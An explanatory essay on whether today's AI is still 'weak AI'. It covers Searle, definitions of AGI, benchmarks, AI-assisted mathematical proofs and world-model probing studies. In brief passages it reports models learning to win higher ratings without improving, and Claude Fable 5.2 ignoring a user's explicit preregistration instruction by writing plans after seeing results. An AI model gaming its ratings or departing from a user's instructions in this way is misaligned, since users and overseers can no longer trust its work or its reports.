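# Is present-day AI still weak AI? How to judge progress toward general intelligence

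## What is meant by weak, narrow and general AI?

The terms weak AI, narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) involve two different distinctions. "Weak" originally concerned whether a machine has a mind, while "narrow" and "general" describe how many different things it can do. Popular writing often uses weak and narrow as synonyms, and the widespread view that present-day AI is still weak AI mixes the two ideas.

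Today the argument is mostly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It learns to predict the next word in a passage of text, and often learns from images and sound as well. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

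### Having a mind

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) separated two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool that helps researchers state their hypotheses about the mind precisely and test them. He used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle objected only to strong AI.

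His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Human readers asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the program understood the story.

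Searle replied with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching some symbols to others by their shape. They call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he passes back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

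The best-known objection is the "systems reply": the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, paper and symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. A defender can say that the man's head now holds two subsystems and that only one of them knows Chinese, but Searle thought this begged the question. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer updated in July 2026, Bergmann and Downie (2024) take the decades of debate as a sign that there is no scientific consensus on what "understanding" is.

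If the argument is sound, two systems can behave identically while only one of them understands anything. No test of performance could then show that a machine is strong AI.

### Range of ability

A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks and cannot apply its skill to others. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A general system matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks.

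A system could be general and still weak. Suppose the rules in the Chinese room covered far more than restaurant stories, so that the man could also return correct tax forms, geometry proofs, medical advice and passable jokes, all in Chinese. The room would then be general in its range, but by Searle's argument it would be as weak as before, because the man would still be matching shapes. Searle intended the argument to apply this broadly. He wrote that nothing in it depended on the details of Schank's program and that it applied to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena" (a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer). In principle, a system could also be strong without being general, such as a machine that had the mental life of a mouse but could not do any of these tasks.

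AI systems differ in skill as well as breadth. George Musser's September 2026 article for Scientific American, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. He reasons that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that a model that has mastered this task can attempt an open-ended set of others. Most definitions of AGI, however, require a system to be both broad and skilled.

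### Where the term AGI comes from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He warned that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could set off a new arms race, since rivals would feel pressure to strike or rearm first. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) quote his definition in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take over wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they need not be conscious, so his definition set aside Searle's question.

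Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and others invented it again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls emailing friends for help with the title of a book he was preparing with Cassio Pennachin, because he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, say this was in 2001. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues cite it as 2007. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after Legg's suggestion.

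The name AGI suited a small group of researchers who wanted to return to the field's original goal of building real thinking machines. At the time, Goertzel told Musser, anyone who talked of doing so was taken for "a nutcase". Goertzel and Pennachin's book defined AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. This added learning to Gubrud's test, which was whether a machine could replace people in an operation. Current definitions still differ roughly over whether to require learning.

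### Three current definitions

In its charter, OpenAI uses AGI to mean systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bergmann and Downie, drawing on a 2023 DeepMind paper, point out that this definition omits abilities whose economic value is hard to state, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They add that it is unclear whether a machine "outperforms" humans at a job it could do but that people won't let it do for legal or ethical reasons.

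Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI by human cognitive abilities. They list ten faculties that it should match: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They look at what a system accomplishes and take no position on how it does so. Their list covers what a system can do but leaves out its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. They also warn that cognitive tests cannot replace trials in the workplace where the system is meant to be used.

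*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. To count as AGI, a system must have at least as wide a range of cognitive abilities as such a person and be at least as good at using them. The paper groups these abilities under ten headings, which it turns into a percentage score. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The paper deliberately excludes motor skills, touch and the specialised know-how for which employers pay. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, Hendrycks and Song's definition also excludes acting autonomously and does not settle whether performing well in response to a person's prompts is enough.

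| | OpenAI's charter | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the system must match | "Humans", unspecified | Adults with at least upper secondary education | A well-educated adult |
| Physical labour | Not mentioned | Barely covered: movement is one kind of output | Excluded |
| Working without supervision | Required | Planning and self-control are on the list | Not required |
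| Speed | Not mentioned | Measured separately from the ten faculties | One of the ten abilities |

These differences can change whether a real system counts as general AI. Software that did most office work unaided but kept no memory from one day to the next might meet OpenAI's definition but would fail the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. A system that passed every cognitive test with a person guiding it, but went off track after an hour of working alone, would meet the Hendrycks definition and fail OpenAI's. None of the three definitions clearly requires manual work. The DeepMind paper of 2023 noted that OpenAI had closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company did not have manual work in mind, but its charter's wording does not exclude it.

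Some critics think the whole exercise is misguided. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term lacks a precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of whoever offers them. This criticism is somewhat persuasive when applied to a company's charter, or to the executives who declared in September 2026 that AGI was here or close without naming a definition or a test. It is less persuasive when applied to the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. That paper has more than thirty authors, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and it describes its tasks in enough detail for an outsider to check whether a system can do them.

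### The claim that this is still the era of weak AI

*Strong AI vs. Weak AI*, an explainer on the technology website Built In last updated in July 2025, gives a typical version of the claim. It describes strong AI as still theoretical and today's AI as "narrow AI, previously called weak AI", which excels at very specific tasks. It groups GPT-4, a language model, with AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. Bergmann and Downie are a little more cautious. They call "nearly all current AI" narrow, on the grounds that such systems cannot learn new tasks on their own.

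Others emphasise understanding. In KPCW's radio programme *AI sounds smart but still doesn't understand* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI still lacks common sense, self-awareness and a grounding in the real world. She also described its "jagged intelligence", meaning that it performs brilliantly on one task and fails on another that people find easy. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* quotes Pearl's 2018 book, which credited deep learning with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". Pearl objected that such systems find statistical patterns but have no grasp of cause and effect. His criticism predates the models now in use, so it needs checking against them.

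Emotion is another proposed difference between AI and human intelligence. According to ARY News' *Steve Wozniak says AI lacks real understanding and human emotion* (2026), Apple's co-founder finds that AI tools often miss the intent behind a question, and he thinks they cannot match human thought without emotion and empathy. He also says he mostly avoids these tools, so he is speaking as an occasional user. Julie Weeds, a professor of AI at the University of Sussex, writes in *Imitating human intelligence* that AI can identify emotions in others but does not feel them and cannot empathise.

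Taken together, these statements contain at least four claims that evidence could support or refute:

1. Today's systems can do only narrow tasks. A single system that handled many unrelated tasks, including some for which nobody had specifically trained it, would count against this.
2. They do not understand the world. In a testable form, this means that they lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and change, and so cannot predict the results of events and actions.
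3. They cannot read people. Reading people includes recognising what someone feels, and also theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, knows or intends.
4. They cannot learn new things as people do. A new employee works out unfamiliar problems on the spot and keeps the skill afterwards. Researchers call the lasting part continual learning: gaining knowledge or skill from experience after training has ended.

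Each of these could be true while the others are false. Weeds, for instance, says AI has made great strides in imitating reasoning, planning and even creativity, but denies that it understands what words mean to people. Her remarks about feeling, like Mitchell's about self-awareness, belong with Searle's question about minds. A test can show whether a system recognises grief in a voice, but not whether it has ever felt grief.

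### How researchers test such claims

Researchers usually compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Early benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of questions and answers. Many newer ones test agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent booking a trip, for example, will search for flights, compare them, fill in forms and try something else when a page fails to load.

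Every model takes a test through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The choice of harness can greatly change the model's score. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and discover the goal without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness that works for any company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

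Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people use the whole system and its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator.

Interpreting a score also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues would test a large sample of adults who represent the population and have finished secondary school, giving them the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the system. They would then compare the system's results with the range of human results. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample on each one, while a system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost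 everyone in it. The choice of people matters as much as the choice of questions, because a system that outscores most adults may still score well below a specialist.

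## Are today's AI systems still limited to narrow tasks?

Deep Blue was built to take in a chess position and return a move, so it couldn't be given any other task. To choose a move, it searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned much of its skill from human games and from playing against itself, but it too could only take in a board position and return a move.

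Claude Fable 5.2, a language model from Anthropic, is not limited to narrow tasks. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who used it before its public launch, asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. He writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he could find no public instructions for doing this. The model studied the code of two existing apps for the keyboard to learn how to light its keys and detect input from its controls, and then wrote six games. Mollick also asked it to plan a business, rebuild a literature course and carry out economic research.

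A single system that attempts all of these is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. It is much less clear how much its abilities vary from field to field, and whether skill in one helps it in another.

### How training produces breadth and jaggedness

A language model gets its breadth from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in text from almost every field people write about. Predicting the next line of a contract takes some knowledge of law, predicting the next line of a program takes some knowledge of programming, and a single network has to do both. Because its input and output are text, people can give it any task they can write down. To operate a computer, the model receives a picture or description of the screen and writes out the next click or keystroke.

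Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a model tries to solve an equation 64 times and gets the right answer five times. A short program can pick out those five attempts, and the developer adjusts the network to make similar solutions more likely. Code is just as easy to check, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. But if the task is to explain why a line of poetry is moving, all 64 attempts may sound plausible, and no simple program can sort them. Developers can ask people or other models to rate the answers, but human ratings are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to get higher ratings without getting better at the task.

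This difference probably explains much of the jaggedness that Melanie Mitchell described. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where results can be checked automatically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects these methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

Leading models also differ in their strengths. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. Yet it trailed Opus 5.5 in programming and three other models in knowledge work. It also led a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers, but scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

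### Mathematics

Mathematics is an extreme case of a checkable subject because software can check an entire proof. The proofs described below all have a version in Lean, a programming language that requires every logical step to be explicit. A small core program, the kernel, rejects any step that does not follow from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the problem they care about.

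#### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), mathematicians had not known for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. Viscosity, a fluid's resistance to motion, tends to even out irregularities. If it sometimes fails to, the fluid's speed could become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blow-up.

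OpenAI's system constructed a flow in which this happens. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes a vortex that spirals towards a central point and speeds up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and two of the Clay Institute's official statements of the problem allow such a force.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the solution, using a model the company had not released. According to OpenAI's timetable, quoted by Willison (2026), the agents took about 88 hours to reach their result, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify the Lean version.

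People chose the problem and launched the agents, but how much the approach depended on outside work is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, with much help from Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex. They made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of their work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. By his account, the company said the model did not look up user data, but it did not answer the question about training. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

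The written proof has run into more problems than the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the two do not match. In one lemma, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code establishes, so the successful Lean check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. The mismatch is "unlikely to be fatal", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. On 20 November, Gulf News reported that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but still needed full vetting.

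That same day Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It implies that prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, are spread about as evenly as they could be. More precisely, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard smooth estimate by no more than a constant times √*x* · log *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1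 million.

Alpöge contributed the strategy. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof, which settles a similar question in an easier area of mathematics. It uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other crucial steps. Alpöge said that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", according to a Hindustan Times report on the announcement. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense.

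An earlier attempt relied much less on human mathematics. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. In August Anthropic announced an improvement to a long-standing result related to the hypothesis, but no proof. The contrast suggests that expert direction still made a difference in the autumn, although the model may also have improved by then.

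The machine checks of the full proof are unusually thorough. The original Lean code had 17 million lines, and a day after its release the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in it. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the result. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

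Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted this version too. Alpöge later said he was joking when he spoke of a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

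Mathematicians have made less progress in understanding the argument. Rubinstein's explanatory draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen intermediate claims it does not prove. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on the core of the argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, written around the same time, found no substantiated report of a fundamental error, but also no complete review by independent human readers. The Clay Institute will not pay its prize until a solution has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and withstood two years of scrutiny.

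#### How much the proofs show

Selection might account for some of this success. An AI company can try many famous problems and announce the ones that happen to suit its system, and OpenAI did set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem. Yudkowsky argues that this explanation fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the problem to watch.

The proofs also rely heavily on mathematicians' earlier work. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind most of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed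 in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, thinks that ten Balabans could have finished the proof by the 1990s. The second half of the problem, known as the mass gap, has no such groundwork, and he guesses that a solution is far off. On this evidence, current systems are very good at completing a difficult research programme, but it is harder to judge how well they could start one without earlier work to build on.

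### Work and everyday life

Few jobs have an automatic checker like Lean, so researchers who test AI on ordinary work need people to judge the results. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers work in fields such as manufacturing, government, finance and sales. Professionals compare a model's finished work with an experienced human's, without knowing which is which. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say in *GDPx* that GDPval is still the most popular general-purpose benchmark in announcements of new models. They consider it "woefully inadequate" for today's systems because OpenAI designed the tasks before agents were in real use.

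OpenAI researchers have since built a benchmark for everyday tasks. They began with national surveys of how people spend their time and dropped activities that AI cannot help with, such as sleeping. They surveyed around 4,000 people, then had about 100 ChatGPT users write tasks, the personal details they would give the model, and rubrics for judging the answers. The users had to show that they knew the subject. For instance, someone who proposed a financial planning task was expected to have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

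GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall on OpenAI's everyday task benchmark, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, had scored 49.3%. Astra scored 93.1% for finding the right kindergarten after a move, 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with newly diagnosed diabetes, and 98% for managing volunteers ahead of a flood. The same model wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, so one system now handles both formal mathematics and everyday planning. The percentages need some caution because OpenAI wrote the test and graded its own model, and a rubric score does not show how well a competent friend would have done the same task.

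GDPx gives a very different impression. Kan and his co-authors, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, built it with 14 specialist data companies. It covers eleven fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money:

- chip design, hardware design and software engineering
- cybersecurity
- biology and materials science
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI)

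The best model scored 12%, and the leader varied by field. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading; Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering; and GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and self-improvement. In finance and law, almost every model scored exactly zero.

The 12% score is low partly because GDPx was designed to contain problems that current models rarely solve, so it doesn't mean that these models fail at 88% of professional work. Some of the failures are also refusals. Opus 5.5 and Astra have safety classifiers, filters that block answers on dangerous subjects, and these lower their scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Comparing the models with humans would be difficult too, since a good chip designer would presumably fail most of the biology tasks. Because GDPx covers only hard professional problems, its low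 score is consistent with Astra's 80% on errands.

### Where Claude Fable 5.2 fell short

Mollick's trials show in some detail what goes wrong in a piece of work, which a benchmark score does not. They are one user's experience and have no comparison group, but he chose fields in which he or other readers could judge the results.

Mollick asked Fable for a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted the plan at the end of a semester. Fable estimated a 20–40% chance of success. But the plan relied on some infrastructure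 that did not exist yet, and Mollick ended the experiment before launch because he worried that the business would take people's money and give them little in return. The trial shows that Fable can plan a business, but not whether it can run one.

Another task was to make a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable produced a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list and notes drawn from his published scholarship. It also set other agents to check its claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors, and he thinks the work would have taken people months. Fable's weaknesses were in taste. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game in which visitors had to ring bells. When Mollick asked for commentary on the poems' rhythm and word choice,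 Fable wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He is unsure how much of this to blame on his own vague instructions.

For the academic paper, Fable had to find an open question in entrepreneurship research and answer it. It chose the effect of registration fees on new companies. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable change, which suggests that the extra companies were not doing much business. Mollick rates the paper as better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

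He also considers it unpublishable as it stands. It is 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had asked for preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypothesis and methods before seeing any results, but Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results were in. No human has fully checked the findings.

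These failures fit the account of training given above. Most are failures of judgement, such as not knowing when a page is boring or when a paper is long enough, and no automatic check exists for either. The preregistration failure is different because Mollick had given an explicit instruction, and anyone could have checked whether the model followed it.

### A large bundle of narrow skills?

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still deny that these systems are general. On this view, a language model is a huge collection of separate narrow skills, such as writing Python, answering tax questions and planning meals, that users reach through the same chat window. Adding more skills would make the collection larger but not more general.

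The two views lead to different predictions about transfer, which is improvement in one field from practice in another. A developer could take two copies of the same pretrained model, give one extra training on physics problems alone, and test both on contract disputes. If the skills are separate, the physics training should make no difference. If it taught something general, such as checking an assumption before relying on it, the copy with extra training should do better on contracts. Another sign of general ability would be success at tasks that combine skills in ways no training example did.

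Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the leading models, because developers train them on many fields at once and don't publish full details of the training material. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it favours the bundle. Kan and his co-authors found that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses across the fields of GDPx, as one would expect if a company's choice of training tasks determined where its models do well. Yudkowsky's prediction about testable tasks is also compatible with a bundle, because a training method that works in every field could still have to build each skill separately.

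Other evidence is hard to explain without some transfer. The keyboard had no public instructions, so Fable had to combine reading unfamiliar code, controlling hardware and designing games. The Riemann proof connects prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions, which belong to other parts of number theory. It also applies an idea from a setting where the original technique worked to one where it did not. But this transfer was within mathematics, and Alpöge supplied the analogy. Astra's high score for organising flood volunteers would be stronger evidence of transfer if OpenAI could show that it had never trained the model on similar tasks.

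The evidence shows that today's AI systems can do more than narrow tasks. Deep Blue's skill at chess did not help it play even draughts, whereas a current model can combine programming, research and writing to handle a single unfamiliar request. It is still unclear how much training in one field improves a model's performance in distant ones. Problems unlike anything in the model's training, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, test this more directly than any list of accomplishments.

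## Do today's AI systems understand how the world works?

"Understanding the world" can mean at least three things. It can mean knowing facts, such as that ice melts at 0°C. It can mean being able to predict what will happen, for example to an ice cube on a radiator or in a pan of hot oil, which takes a world model. It can also mean knowing from experience what a word refers to, as someone who has held ice does. Someone can have one kind of understanding without another. A toddler, for example, can predict that a dropped cup will fall without knowing any facts about gravity.

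Knowledge of facts can be tested by asking questions. Current language models can recall far more facts than any one person, although they also invent some answers. A world model can be tested by setting up an unfamiliar situation and comparing the system's prediction with what happens. No test of performance can show whether a system has experiences, as Searle's Chinese room illustrates.

Success in one of these areas is weak evidence of success in the others. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that a system can reason about the equations of fluids, but not that it can predict where a spilled drink will run.

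### Looking for a world model inside a network

A system can give correct answers by relying on memorised patterns, so researchers also look inside it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. If the model keeps track of something, such as the positions of the pieces in a game, these numbers should contain that information.

Researchers look for a model's internal representation of the world with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read one piece of information from the model's activations. They record the activations at many moments for which they know the right answer, train the probe on some of these and test it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might never use it. To check whether it does, researchers edit the activations and see whether the model's output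 changes to match.

The best-known experiments of this kind used the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap, so a single move can change many squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to continue lists of moves with a legal move. It was given only the lists, never a board, but a probe could recover the board position from its activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the exact state of a game you are still playing, which means that whoever laid them out must have been keeping track of the game.

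The researchers then changed the activations to represent a different board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which means it was using the stored board to choose them.

The original study needed fairly complex probes, which might have computed the board themselves from simpler clues. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a much simpler probe works if squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

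The stored board may be incomplete, however. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained an Othello model to write out the whole board. The model often got squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept enough of the board to do the task it was originally trained for. Othello is also a tiny world with fixed rules, so success there doesn't show that a language model has an equally good model of kitchens or economies.

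### A street map learned from taxi routes

A program can pass a simple test of legal moves without any world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

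Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east, and trained networks to predict the next turn. Some networks learned from the shortest routes between two points, and others from random walks. By ordinary standards the networks did very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were legal, and 97% of the routes from the main network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

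Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination can take the same routes from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored only 0.10 and the random-walk network scored 0.50.

The researchers also drew the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional mistakes did not seem to explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

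The shortest-route network also performed badly with detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Replacing 10% reduced the share to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random.

#### A second look at the map

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged part of this account in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map of Manhattan. For 99.6% of the intersections they examined, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the activations when the taxi was there.

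To show that the network used this map, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose pairs of corners that were each one move from the same destination but required different turns to reach it. While the taxi was at one corner, they edited the activations to represent the other. The network then chose the right turn for the new corner in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 0% without the edit. The team also found what they call a goal compass, a set of activations that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had trouble reaching distant destinations.

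Beckmann and colleagues found that most of the errors behind this strange map occurred when the network lost track of its location. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. Its training included very few long trips that were still far from their destination. On such trips, the pattern for the current intersection weakened, and the pattern for a different one sometimes took over. The network then chose a turn that was legal at that other intersection, like a driver with a good map who is mistaken about which street she is on. When the team strengthened the correct pattern, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

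This largely overturns the conclusion that the random-walk network had no coherent map, although the network did make errors on the road. The original conclusion holds up better for the shortest-route networks, where the same method could reliably identify only 13–17% of intersections. Learning to predict turns can therefore produce an accurate map or a poor one, depending on the training data, and a high rate of legal turns is not enough to tell which.

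These networks are far smaller than today's chatbots and learned only routes, so they do not show what is inside Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The 2024 study also ran a related test on language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and scored 0.21 out of 1. This evidence is old, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. It also calls for caution because the taxi network gave inconsistent answers too, yet turned out to contain an accurate map.

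### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between any two bodies, F = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to much else, including falling apples and tides.

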